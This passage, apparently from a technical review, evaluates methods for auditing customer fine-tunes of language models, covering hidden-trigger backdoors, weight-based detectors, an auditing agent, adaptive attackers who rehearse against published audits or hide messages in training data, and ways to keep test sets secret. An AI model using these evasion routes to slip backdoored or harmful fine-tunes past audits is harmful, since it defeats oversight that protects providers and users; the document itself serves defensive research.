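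Even a tiny cosine can be informative in a space this large. The query and value matrices of the Llama model have about 670 million entries, and two random directions in that space would typically have a cosine of about 0.00004. This comparison is crude because weight updates aren't random, but a faint common component may be enough to rank fine-tunes. It is less clear that such a component would support a stable threshold.

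The ordering also held for larger models, with rank correlations of 0.994 for Qwen3-14B and 0.960 for Qwen3-32B. In both models, TRACE perfectly separated fine-tunes with 5% contamination from those with none, but with only three fine-tunes on each side, a random score would do that 5% of the time.

### Scores and successful attacks

To test whether the score predicts behaviour, Bao and colleagues attacked 300 fine-tunes with four automated methods for getting around refusals. A separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The correlations between the TRACE score and the attack success rate were:

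| Base model | Rank correlation | After adjusting for type and length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.931 | 0.52 |
| Qwen | 0.887 | 0.31 |
| OLMo | 0.854 | 0.30 |
| Mistral | 0.716 | −0.18 |

The first column mixes fine-tunes that learned to comply, to refuse or to do ordinary tasks. Any score that separates these groups will correlate with attack success, as Paul's classifier did. The second column compares only fine-tunes with the same kind and amount of training. Among these, a higher score predicts more successful attacks moderately well for Llama, weakly for Qwen and OLMo, and not for Mistral. The score therefore can't replace a test of the model's answers.

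### Comparison with five other methods

Bao and colleagues ran TRACE and five other methods on the same fine-tunes. "Spectral" is their version of a classifier based on singular values, and the table gives the average AUROC over the four models:

| Method | Same data sources | Matched refusals | Other public collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.911 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
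| Update norm | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| Spectral | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.632 | 0.664 |
| Watch the Weights | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.613 | 0.661 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.435 | 0.152 | 0.333 | 0.353 |
| CANARY | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.734 | 0.727 |

TRACE did best in every test. Its results were better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, probably because the tests on unfamiliar data included no contamination rates below 5%, where TRACE is weakest.

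The size of TRACE's lead is hard to interpret. The update norm is the only competitor that needed no adaptation, and TRACE clearly beats it. The other four are simplified or rebuilt versions, and all the changes seem likely to matter:

- **Spectral.** The paper cites Paul for this method, but the version it tests is closer to the single-layer classifier from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Paul used all 28 layers and included the directions of the updates, which carried at least ten times as much weight in the classifier as size or shape. The tested version has no information about direction, which is what TRACE relies on.
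- **Watch the Weights.** Zhong and Raghunathan designed this method to monitor conversations, and it gives no score for a whole fine-tune. The adapted version compares the input directions of two updates and ignores the sign and strength of each change. If one update were the exact opposite of another, this version would treat them as identical. It is therefore poorly suited to telling compliance from refusal.
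- **PEFTGuard.** The adapted version shrinks each update by pooling, which merges neighbouring entries, before its neural network processes it. When Sun and colleagues replaced their network's first layer with average pooling, accuracy fell from 98% to 50% and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.742.
- **CANARY.** Parekh had released no code, so the researchers rebuilt the method from its description. Their version encodes the two hidden states separately and then subtracts, while the original encodes the difference. It also uses one fixed set of 30 prompts instead of prompts from the customer's field. All the adapters in the comparison were low-rank, which had already weakened the original.

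TRACE, by contrast, was tested in the setting it was built for. The results are good evidence that comparing directions works for this task, but they don't show that the original methods would have done as badly.

PEFTGuard's AUROC of 0.152 is further from 0.5 than any other competitor's. In about 85% of comparisons, it gave a higher harm score to the model that had learned to refuse than to the one that had learned to comply. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.848, second only to TRACE. The researchers were right not to reverse them after seeing the test results. A provider would have had little reason to reverse them in advance, because the AUROC on the familiar data sources was 0.435, close to guessing.

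At contamination rates of 1% and 2%, PEFTGuard's AUROC against matched refusals was 0.000, so every refusal fine-tune outscored every harmful one for all four models. At higher rates the AUROC was 0.14 to 0.30. The separation was clearest when only one or two of the 100 answers differed, although we would expect it to be clearest when many did. The refusal and harmful fine-tunes may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't report. If so, the same difference could have affected TRACE's results at 1% and 2%.

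### Hidden triggers

TRACE's references represent models that answer harmful requests openly. To test TRACE on a different kind of harm, Bao and colleagues used a public dataset that teaches a model to give toxic answers when a prompt contains the trigger word "SolidGoldMagikarp". When half the training examples contained the trigger, at least 99.7% of answers to prompts with it were toxic, compared with at most 0.5% of answers to prompts without it.

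The fine-tunes for the audit had the trigger in 1% to 50% of their training examples. TRACE's average AUROC on them was 0.232, so the models with a trigger usually looked safer than the clean ones. The AUROC fell as the trigger became more common in the data, and it was zero at 25% and 50%.

The scoring method suggests how this can happen. In an invented example, a clean fine-tune has coefficients of 0.10 for the harmful average and 0.90 for the harmless one, which gives a score of 0.10. A fine-tune with a trigger might have coefficients of 0.05 and 0.95, plus a large component in a direction that neither average covers. That component contains the trigger, but the fit leaves it out, so the score is 0.05. The researchers don't explain why fine-tunes with triggers score below clean ones instead of overlapping with them.

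Reversing the score would not help, because openly harmful fine-tunes would then look safe. Flagging both very high and very low scores would catch both kinds of harmful fine-tune, but it would also flag customers who train their models to refuse, because that lowers the score too.

The researchers' solution was to add a third average, μ_T, from 24 fine-tunes with the trigger. The auditor fits all three averages and counts both harmful coefficients:

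s = (γ_C + γ_T) / (γ_C + γ_T + γ_N)

| AUROC on hidden triggers | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | OLMo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.260 | 0.385 | 0.146 | 0.135 | 0.232 |
| With trigger references | 0.719 | 0.615 | 0.990 | 0.563 | 0.721 |

Much of the improvement comes from Qwen, and the OLMo result is still close to guessing. The new references also had the same trigger and came from the same dataset as the test models, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would detect a different trigger. An auditor with 24 examples of an attack knows far more than a provider usually would. With eight references instead of 24, the AUROC was only about 0.35.

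The exact overall AUROCs are uncertain because they don't match the paper's results for the six individual trigger rates. Each rate has the same number of test models, so if the clean models were also the same, the average over the rates should equal the overall AUROC. With the original references, the average is 0.135 but the overall figure is 0.232. With the new ones, the average is 0.668 and the overall figure is 0.721. There were only five clean fine-tunes per base model, so small changes in the comparison could have a large effect on the AUROC.

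Sun and colleagues reported a perfect 1.000 for the original PEFTGuard, but the adapted version scored 0.565 on the same dataset and trigger. This gap is the strongest sign that the adaptation weakened PEFTGuard, though differences in the training adapters may also have contributed.

A reference that excluded changes learned from ordinary examples might work better than μ_T. The 24 updates used to compute μ_T contain these changes, and so do clean fine-tunes. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) removes most such changes by representing a hidden trigger as the weights of a model with the trigger minus the weights of a model trained on the same task without it.

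Adding the trigger references also made TRACE slightly worse at its original task. The AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.875 on the familiar data sources and from 1.000 to 0.954 on the new collection. Many scores shifted substantially, so a provider would have to reset its thresholds each time it added references for a new kind of attack.

### What a provider would have to prepare

References work for only one base model, so a provider needs a new set for every model it offers. The full set has 16 fine-tunes in each of the three groups, but four per group did nearly as well for Llama and Mistral, and eight for Qwen and OLMo. The smaller sets take 12 to 24 short training runs per base model, each with 64 examples on a single GPU. Each kind of hidden trigger could add another 24 runs. Once the references exist, an audit takes only a few matrix calculations.

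All the fine-tunes in these experiments came from supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Bao and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, training in several stages, models above 32 billion parameters, or customers who know about the audit and try to evade it. They also did not test preference training, which Paul used to make damaged adapters. A provider that offers preference training would need to check whether references from supervised training still work, and might have to train a separate set.

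## How the methods hold up against someone who adapts to them

Nearly all the detection rates given so far come from attacks that weren't designed to beat the audit. Egler and colleagues, for example, based their eight harmful fine-tunes on methods that other researchers had published before there was an auditing agent to evade. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the audit works and designs the fine-tune to pass it. The agent's detection rate of 56.2% is an estimate for attackers who don't know about the audit, and there is little reason to expect the same rate against adaptive attackers.

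Knowing the audit helps an attacker because every check has gaps that follow from its design. A behavioural test covers only the inputs it tries, which is why Qi and colleagues' hidden-trigger model looked fairly safe on 330 standard requests. Statistical tests are limited to the kinds of change their designers built them on. Even when no one was trying to defeat them, PEFTGuard was usually close to guessing on unfamiliar kinds of trigger, and TRACE tended to score models with a hidden trigger as safer than clean ones.

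Lelle's prompt test shows how hard it is to close such gaps by adding more inputs. After training with the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", Qwen reacted to "RFC" but Llama reacted to "per", so an auditor can't predict which phrases will set off a given model. With a trigger about an administrator's override, which worked 67% to 90% of the time in three adapters, Qwen learned a combination of several words. No unrelated phrase on the list came close to setting it off. Once Lelle removed every related phrase, the main statistic was useless. A second statistic, the average success rate over all the phrases, flagged two of the three adapters, and the third was right on the threshold. Lelle warns that an attacker who knows the phrases auditors commonly use could choose a trigger unlike any of them.

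An auditor can also search for a trigger instead of using a fixed list. Lelle tried a simple search adapted from an older method, Neural Cleanse. The search starts from 64 random prefixes and repeatedly alters the best one. It perfectly separated three harmful adapters from three harmless ones, but random scores would also do that 5% of the time. Lelle has not yet reported results for harder cases, such as adapters whose trigger works only some of the time.

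### Rehearsing against a published audit

An attacker who can run a check privately can get past it without understanding it, by making many harmful fine-tunes and submitting only one that passes. Egler and colleagues have published the code for their agent, and Bao and colleagues have done the same for TRACE. If an audit catches 95% of a certain kind of harmful fine-tune, an attacker who makes and tests 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). This calculation assumes that the 20 results are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, because fine-tunes made in similar ways will often pass or fail together.

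Fine-tunes of the same general kind can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. Zhong and Raghunathan first trained their fully fine-tuned models on a small dataset of uneven quality. Watch the Weights then flagged 56% of the answers to prompts with one type of trigger and 73% with another. After they rebuilt the dataset, it flagged 100% and 93%. The earlier models were partly incoherent and so less useful to an attacker, but the change shows that a detection rate can depend on details that no one chose in order to evade detection.

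Someone who uploads a finished adapter can adapt the most, because they could use a training procedure that penalises whatever the audit measures. Lelle's description of the attacker allows for this, but all the adapters in the experiments came from ordinary training on altered data. Lelle also leaves out attackers who use several triggers, or triggers that work only in certain contexts.

### What researchers have tried

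Few of the studies include a test in which someone tries to get past the method:

| Audit | What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent | Training data meant to distract the agent | All attempts failed, but no figures |
| CANARY | Harmful answers in harmless-sounding clinical language | AUROC 1.000 |
| CANARY | Noise in the weight updates | AUROC 0.953–0.980 |
| CANARY | Rank-4 LoRA adapters | AUROC 0.815–0.862 |
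| PEFTGuard | Random noise added to adapters | No harmful adapter escaped |
| TRACE | Different training settings, not chosen to evade | Order of scores kept, values shifted |
| Watch the Weights | Nothing | "Not adversarially robust", according to its designers |
| Lelle's phrases and norms | Nothing | – |
| Classifier using 20 weight statistics | Nothing | – |

Egler and colleagues don't find their own failed attempts very reassuring. They expect a sophisticated attacker to use data that the agent can't understand or that misleads it, such as messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, or examples written to convince the agent that the dataset is harmless. The agent already had more trouble with a code hidden in lines of poetry than with a simple substitution code, because it had to keep track of word order over a long passage. A provider could now run the agent on a much stronger model than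 Claude Sonnet 4, which would probably help with hidden codes, but attackers can use stronger models too.

Parekh tested the three adaptations against CANARY on the smallest model, at contamination rates from 2% to 15%. All three are general changes that someone might make without looking at a CANARY score. The results suggest rewording and random noise are poor ways to evade CANARY, but they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who trains a model specifically to lower the score.

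Sun and colleagues added noise to harmful adapters for Llama-2-7B and measured how it affected both detection and the attack. In one setting, the adapters still classified 92% of ordinary examples correctly and the trigger still worked 95% of the time, but PEFTGuard caught every adapter. More noise made the adapters worse at both their task and the attack, and did not help them evade detection. They also considered a more capable attacker who trains their own classifier, alters an adapter until it fools that classifier, and hopes it will fool PEFTGuard too. This would be easier for an attacker who had a copy of PEFTGuard itself.

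Zhong and Raghunathan write that an attacker could defeat Watch the Weights by disrupting the matching between the two models' weights that the method relies on. They add that a provider could notice this from the size of the weight difference. A provider that accepts only LoRA adapters also has some protection, because a low-rank update can't rearrange a whole model.

The closest thing to a test of TRACE against an adaptive attacker is Bao and colleagues' experiment with different training settings. The order of the scores barely changed, so an attacker is unlikely to change the ranking much this way, but could still push a particular fine-tune's score below a fixed threshold. They also found that scores from a quarter of the layers, evenly spaced, had rank correlations of 0.968 to 0.987 with the contamination rate. Harmful training apparently leaves evidence throughout the model, at least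 when nobody is trying to confine it.

None of the LoRA studies that rely on simple weight statistics tested their methods against an attacker who knew the statistics. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues leave that test to future work in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), another version of their paper.

### Does a low-rank adapter defeat the attacker too?

Parekh responds to CANARY's weak result on rank-4 adapters by calling low rank a "self-defeating evasion strategy". The argument is that a low-rank adapter limits how much fine-tuning can change the model, so the restriction that helps the adapter escape detection should also limit the lasting harm it can do.

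This may be partly true, but Parekh does not report a harm rate for the rank-4 models, so we can't tell whether CANARY missed dangerous models or models that had barely changed. Sun and colleagues' noise experiment is more informative because it measures both the chance of escaping detection and how much the noise weakens the attack.

Another flaw in the argument is that rank limits only the number of directions in which an update can act, not the update's size. If harmful behaviour needs only a few directions, a low-rank adapter can produce it in full.

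Parekh says that the detection-limit formula predicts the rank-4 results, but they don't fit it. According to the formula, the AUROC should rise steeply with the contamination rate. An AUROC of 0.815 at 2% contamination implies

Φ⁻¹(0.815) ≈ 0.90

At 15% contamination, this would be 7.5 times as large, or about 6.7, which corresponds to an AUROC of almost 1. The measured AUROC was 0.862, so adding more harmful data hardly made the rank-4 adapters easier to detect.

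Two other studies measured how much harm low-rank adapters can do, though at rank 8. In Lelle's experiments, 25 trigger examples produced a trigger that worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. The lower rank makes the attack less reliable, but someone whose first prompt injection fails can try another. Bao and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on 10,000 examples and found that attacks succeeded more often as the share of harmful data grew. When 5% of the data was harmful, attacks succeeded 52 percentage points more often on Llama models that had learned to comply than on matched models that had learned to refuse. For Qwen, the gap was 21 points. Rank 4 may weaken an attack further, but Bao and colleagues published only TRACE scores for the rank-4 adapters they trained.

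Many customers would also use a low-rank adapter with no thought of evading an audit, because ranks of 4 and 8 are ordinary choices. In Bao and colleagues' reconstruction of CANARY, the AUROC for rank-8 adapters against ordinary fine-tunes was 0.55 at 1% contamination and never rose above 0.79. It was 0.74 even when every training example was harmful, and low rank is very unlikely to have kept those models safe. The reconstruction differs from the original in ways that may have weakened it, but a provider should test CANARY on adapters of the rank its customers use before relying on it.

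### Theoretical limits on finding hidden triggers

Each failed attempt to evade a test rules out only one attack, but researchers can use theory to study whether any attack would work. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The game starts with an original function f from some class of functions. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker then chooses another function f* from the same class, which must differ from f at x* but agree with it on nearly all inputs. The defender receives a function and an input and has to decide whether the input is a trigger. The class is defendable if the defender can do this reliably whatever the attacker does.

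A simple example shows why the random trigger matters. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every function in the class returns "yes" above some cut-off and "no" below it. To change the output at x*, the attacker has to move the cut-off past x*, which also changes the output for every input in between. If f* may differ from f on at most 0.1% of inputs, x* must lie within 0.001 of the original cut-off. A random trigger falls that close about 0.2% of the time, so the attacker nearly always fails. An attacker who could choose the trigger would succeed by picking a number next to the cut-off.

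At the other extreme, the class contains every possible function. The attacker can then change the answer at x* and nowhere else, so the defender can't detect the change from the answers to other inputs.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it, which means working out an unknown function in the class from examples of its outputs. Learning a cut-off takes only a few examples, while no small set is enough to learn an arbitrary function. When computing power is limited, defence is strictly easier than learning, but defence is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can feasibly work out what it is doing.

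*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that undetectable backdoors exist, and that for certain simple learning algorithms they can stay hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data.

Neither paper shows that a customer could hide a trigger this well in a real language model. The backdoors that survive a full inspection of the weights depend on particular algorithms that learn from random features, and the attacker tampers with the randomness used in training. A customer who only submits data to a provider can't control that randomness. A customer who uploads weights has more freedom, but would still have to build the backdoor into a language model, perhaps through a low-rank adapter, and neither proof shows how. The papers also don't show that ordinary fine-tuning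 produces undetectable triggers, and the triggers in the experiments described earlier often leaked into other answers or left traces in the weights.

The encouraging results don't transfer directly either. Real attackers choose their triggers, and the theory doesn't establish whether language models that differ from a trusted base by a small adapter form a class simple enough to defend. The defender in the game also receives the suspicious input, whereas a provider auditing a model before deployment has to find that input. The game is therefore closer to monitoring a model in use, as Watch the Weights does, than to the other audits. A provider should not expect a guarantee that an audit will find every trigger, but these proofs are no reason to stop looking for the triggers attackers actually use.

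### Combining checks

If each check has different gaps, running several should help. Suppose a provider flags a fine-tune when either of two tests flags it. A harmful fine-tune then escapes only if both tests miss it:

chance that both miss = m₁ × (chance that test 2 misses what test 1 missed)

Here m₁ is the first test's miss rate. If the tests are independent, the second factor is the second test's usual miss rate, m₂. For example, the auditing agent missed 43.8% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate. If a hypothetical, independent weight test missed 30% at a 2% false positive rate, both tests would miss 0.438 × 0.30, or about 13%, of harmful fine-tunes, so together they would catch about 87%.

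But perhaps the agent also misses everything that the weight test misses. Both then miss 30%, and together they catch no more than the weight test alone. False alarms grow in either case. If they are independent, the chance that at least one test flags a harmless fine-tune is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 3%

For 10,000 fine-tunes, of which 100 are harmful, the results would be:

| Rule for flagging | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Share of flags that are right |
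|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| Weight test alone | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| Either test, independent misses | 87 | 295 | 23% |
| Either test, fully overlapping misses | 70 | 295 | 19% |
| Both tests, independent results | 39 | 2 | 95% |

If the agent misses every fine-tune that the weight test misses, adding it to the weight test produces 97 more false alarms and catches nothing new. Requiring both tests to flag a fine-tune produces few false alarms but many more misses. A provider could send fine-tunes flagged by either test to a reviewer and hold back those flagged by both. The 95% in the last row is probably too high, because false alarms may overlap as well. A harmless fine-tune that has lost some of its safety, such as Egler and colleagues' Kashmiri model, could set off both tests.

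Lelle reports some data on combining a behavioural test with a weight test. Across 34 adapters, the rank correlation between the main prompt statistic and the spread of the norms was 0.74, so the two measures were far from independent. Lelle lists six harmful adapters that the prompt test missed when none of its phrases cited an RFC, and the weight test caught all six. The published detection rates imply four or five misses, so the list may use a slightly different rule. The combined test made no errors with any set of phrases.

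On its own, the weight test caught all 30 harmful adapters without a false alarm, so adding the prompt test did not improve detection, though it could help an investigator find out what the trigger was. Combining the tests might be more useful on the 7B model, where the weight test did poorly and the prompt test did well in a smaller trial. But a badly set threshold in one test can spoil the combination. At rank 32, the weight threshold set for rank 16 flagged every harmless adapter, so a rule that flags any adapter flagged by either test would also flag them all, however good the prompt test was.

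Miss rates measured on ordinary attacks don't apply to a fine-tune built to pass both tests. The value of running both then depends on whether getting past one makes it harder to get past the other while keeping the harmful behaviour. Some findings hint that this can happen. The evasion that Zhong and Raghunathan describe would hide a model from their method but should make the weight difference conspicuously large. Lowering the rank made adapters harder for CANARY to detect, but Lelle's norms still separated three harmful rank-8 adapters from three harmless ones. Lelle's result was for a different model and a different kind of attack, however.

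A provider could measure how well its checks hold up against someone who adapts to them by asking skilled testers to beat all the checks at once, then testing how much harm the successful fine-tunes can still do. The number of attempts the testers need would be more informative than multiplying the miss rates of two checks.

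## What keeping the test set secret achieves

An attacker who has a copy of an audit can test fine-tunes against it privately and submit only one that passes. A provider can make this harder by keeping part of the audit secret. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publishes its test requests, thresholds or full method. Hiding some of these helps much more than hiding others. Every verdict a customer receives also reveals a little about the hidden parts.

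### The method, the thresholds, the references and the prompts

A secret method is the worst of these to rely on. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key can be replaced in minutes, but a provider would have to invent a new method to replace a leaked one. Methods tend to leak because researchers publish them, employees change jobs and customers can read their job logs. Hiding a method also stops outside researchers from finding its blind spots before an attacker does. Bao and colleagues, for example, found that TRACE tends to score models with a hidden trigger as safer than clean ones. Providers know about this flaw only because the team tested for it and published the result.

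A secret threshold is a little more useful. An attacker who doesn't know where it lies has to leave a margin, which may mean giving up some of the harmful behaviour. But each pass or fail narrows the range where the threshold could be. An attacker who could set the score at will could halve that range with each submission, and seven submissions would locate the threshold to within one point on a scale of 100.

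For methods like TRACE, the provider could hide its reference fine-tunes, but this protects little because an attacker can train similar ones from public data. Bao and colleagues found that even a single reference of each type kept the scores in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 between score and contamination rate. The scores themselves depended more on the choice of references, typically varying by 0.05 to 0.12 between small sets and by 0.01 to 0.03 between sets with eight references of each type. An attacker's copy of the test would therefore be least reliable for a fine-tune that scores close to the threshold.

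The prompts, or the fixed texts in a likelihood test, are the best thing to keep secret because the provider can replace them, like a cryptographic key, without changing anything else.

### What a secret sample protects

If the provider always used the same 330 published requests, a customer could train the model to refuse those requests in particular. If the provider measured the likelihood shift on published texts, a customer could train the model to keep the probabilities of those texts unchanged. Customers can't do either when they don't know the test items.

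The size of this benefit is unclear. Training a model to refuse 330 varied requests would probably make it refuse many similar ones, just as training on ten harmful examples weakened refusals in general. An attacker exploiting a public test would need a model that refuses the test requests but answers similar ones, and nobody seems to have measured how hard that is to achieve.

Unpredictable test items can work as well as secret ones. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) studies companies that advertise one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. In its method, the company has to commit to a record of the model's hidden-state features before the customer picks random positions in the record to inspect. The method and its library of 96 test prompts are public, but the company can't tailor the record to positions that haven't been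 picked yet. A provider testing fine-tunes could likewise wait until a fine-tune is finished and then draw prompts at random from a very large collection.

No published experiment appears to compare secret and public test sets for audits of fine-tunes. The closest comparison is also in Liu's paper, where an attacker trained a substitute model to pass 64 public test prompts while another 32 stayed secret. The substitute failed on both sets and showed no sign of fitting the public prompts more closely. This is little evidence about the value of secrecy, because the attacker couldn't pass the prompts they knew. A better experiment would give two groups of testers the same number of attempts, show the prompts to only one group, and measure how harmful the fine-tunes that pass are on a separate set of prompts.

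A provider can keep the test set secret more easily than an outside auditor can. The provider runs the test on its own machines, so the customer never receives the prompts. An outside auditor who tests a model through a company's service has to send that company every prompt. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that the prompts could end up in later training data even if a contract forbids it. It proposes running the test inside encrypted hardware that hides the prompts from the company and the model's weights from the auditor.

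### Two limits

Secrecy prevents an attacker from fitting a fine-tune to the exact test items, but the attacker can still fit it to similar ones. Anyone can assemble a similar set from public collections such as HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench, and OpenAI's list of 13 categories shows roughly what to include. An attacker could test the fine-tune on that set and expect a similar harm rate in the real test. This is less worrying for ordinary requests, because a fine-tune that refuses nearly everything in a large and varied substitute set will probably refuse most other requests of the same kind, which is what the provider wants.

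The other, more serious limit is that a secret set of ordinary harmful requests still contains no hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues' hidden-trigger model, which looked fairly safe on 330 published requests, would probably have looked just as safe on another 330 that the provider had kept secret. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent has a better chance of catching some of these models, even though its code is public, because it bases its questions on the customer's data.

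### How verdicts wear out a secret set

Suppose a customer's fine-tune fails, the customer changes the training data, and the next version passes. The new version depends on the secret prompts, even though the customer has never seen them. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models for scoring on hidden data. A score is a fair estimate of a model's true performance only if the model is independent of that data, and it is no longer independent once a team changes it in response to a score.

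The possible damage can be calculated. Take a fine-tune made without any feedback, and suppose that the n secret prompts are a random sample from a larger population of prompts. Hoeffding's inequality says that the harm rate on the sample differs from the rate in the population by more than ε with a probability of at most

2e^(−2nε²)

Now suppose the customer has already received k verdicts of b bits each. A simple pass or fail is one bit. There are 2^(kb) possible histories, and a customer with a fixed plan would respond to each history with one particular fine-tune. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that it is enough to multiply the probability of a misleading result by the number of histories. Setting the product equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

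ε = √((k·b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

The gap between the two harm rates is at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the limits are:

| Verdicts already received | 330 prompts | 3,300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Ten, pass or fail only | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Ten, with a result for each of 4 harm types | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Ten, with a result for each of 13 categories | 0.38 | 0.12 |

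A limit of 0.07, or 7 percentage points, is wider than the ±2.1 points calculated earlier for a harm rate of 4%, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible harm rate. The last two rows correspond to the feedback that Microsoft and OpenAI give. After ten verdicts on 13 categories, a fine-tune could in principle score 0% on the secret prompts and still have a true harm rate of 38%. Bringing the limit back to 0.07 would take about 8,400 prompts.

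These figures are worst-case limits that allow for a customer who makes the best possible use of every bit. The gap is unlikely to exceed them, but they don't show that anyone could reach them. In practice, related categories will often pass or fail together, so 13 results carry less than 13 bits of information. The formula covers only the population from which the provider drew its prompts, so a low limit does not protect against a hidden trigger.

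Experiments show that a hidden dataset can become much less reliable when people receive detailed scores on it. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 columns of random numbers and gave each row one of two labels at random, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then kept the columns that happened to correlate with the labels in both the training data and the hidden holdout, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63%.

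*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards. A competitor submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. The result scores well on the hidden labels, although the competitor has learned nothing about the task. The error grows roughly with √(k/n), as in the formula above. The attack works because a competitor can choose the answer to each test item separately. A fine-tuning customer can't do that without knowing the prompts, so the attack doesn't carry over directly.

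Ordinary use seems to do much less damage. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-rating competition on the contest site Kaggle and found little overfitting to the 3,600 hidden labels used for its leaderboard. They suggest that people often check only whether a new version is clearly better than their previous best, which reveals little about the hidden data. But those teams were trying to build good models, and a provider also has to plan for customers trying to defeat the test.

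### Thresholdout

Until 2015, the only known way to stay safe after each round of feedback was to collect a fresh holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, introduced an alternative called Thresholdout. People can explore a public dataset as much as they like, but an algorithm controls what they learn about a secret one. Neither of their papers concerns fine-tunes, but a provider could adapt the procedure by publishing a practice set of harmful requests and keeping a second set from the same source secret:

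1. Choose a threshold for the difference between the two harm rates, such as 4 percentage points, and add a little random noise to it. Also set a budget for the number of large differences the algorithm may report.
2. Measure the fine-tune's harm rate on the practice set and on the secret set.
3. Add fresh noise to the threshold and compare it with the difference between the two rates.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, report the practice rate. The customer learns only that the secret rate is close to it.
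5. If the difference is above the threshold, report the secret rate with some noise added. Reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget is used up, stop answering.

For example, if a fine-tune has a harm rate of 2% on the practice set and 3% on the secret set, the customer would see 2%. If the rates are 1% on the practice set and 15% on the secret set, the fine-tune has probably been fitted to the practice set. The customer would then see a figure near 15%, such as 14.6%, and the budget would shrink.

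The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Here, it limits each prompt's influence on the report, so a customer can't learn much about individual prompts even from many reports. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with random numbers, Thresholdout's reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

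In theory, Thresholdout can answer an enormous number of questions, as long as the number of large differences grows no faster than about the square of the holdout's size. *The Generic Holdout* notes that with ordinary reuse, the number of questions that can safely be asked grows only in proportion to the holdout's size.

However, the formal guarantee is of little use for a few hundred prompts. For a provider to be 95% confident that the reports on 100 fine-tunes are within 5 points of the truth, the published formula requires about 5.5 million prompts, even with a budget of one large difference. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used less noise in their own experiment. A provider would also have to use less noise and test whether its version resists deliberate attempts to defeat it.

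### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder method gives a new score only when a submission beats the same person's previous best by more than a set step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. In an audit with a step of 2 percentage points, a customer whose first fine-tune has a harm rate of 12% would see 12%. If the second has a rate of 11%, the customer still sees 12%, because the improvement is smaller than the step. If the third has a rate of 6.3%, the customer sees 6%, because the method rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the step.

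The Ladder hides small differences between submissions, which are mostly due to chance and which the majority-vote attack exploits. The reported score can also improve only a limited number of times before it reaches zero, so even a long series of submissions has relatively few possible sequences of reported scores. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, which is far slower than √(k/n) when there are many submissions.

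Another version of the method doesn't need a fixed step. It requires an improvement of at least one standard error, calculated from the differences between two submissions on each test item. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the usual leaderboard became strongly biased, while this version stayed within the range expected by chance. On the real Kaggle submissions, it produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

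The proof is again too weak for a small test, since with ten submissions and 330 prompts it allows an error of more than 40 points whatever the step size. A provider that reports only a pass or fail has less need for the Ladder, because its customers never see a score. The method would be more useful to a provider that wants to show honest customers whether their repairs are working.

Running a separate Ladder for each customer assumes that nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A limit on submissions per account has the same weakness, so the provider needs a way to recognise accounts that belong to the same person.

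### Fresh samples, fewer attempts and coarser verdicts

A provider with enough prompts can draw a completely fresh sample for each fine-tune. Earlier verdicts then give no information about the next set, and the limit for 330 prompts returns to 0.07. This is easiest for methods that need few prompts, such as CANARY, which needs 10 to 30.

Drawing each sample from a fixed bank also helps. With a bank of 10,000 prompts, ten verdicts on 13 categories could make results on the bank differ from those on the wider population by at most 0.07. Results on a random sample of 330 could then differ from those on the bank by up to another 0.07. The total of 0.14 is much better than 0.38, although there is up to a 10% chance that at least one of the two limits fails.

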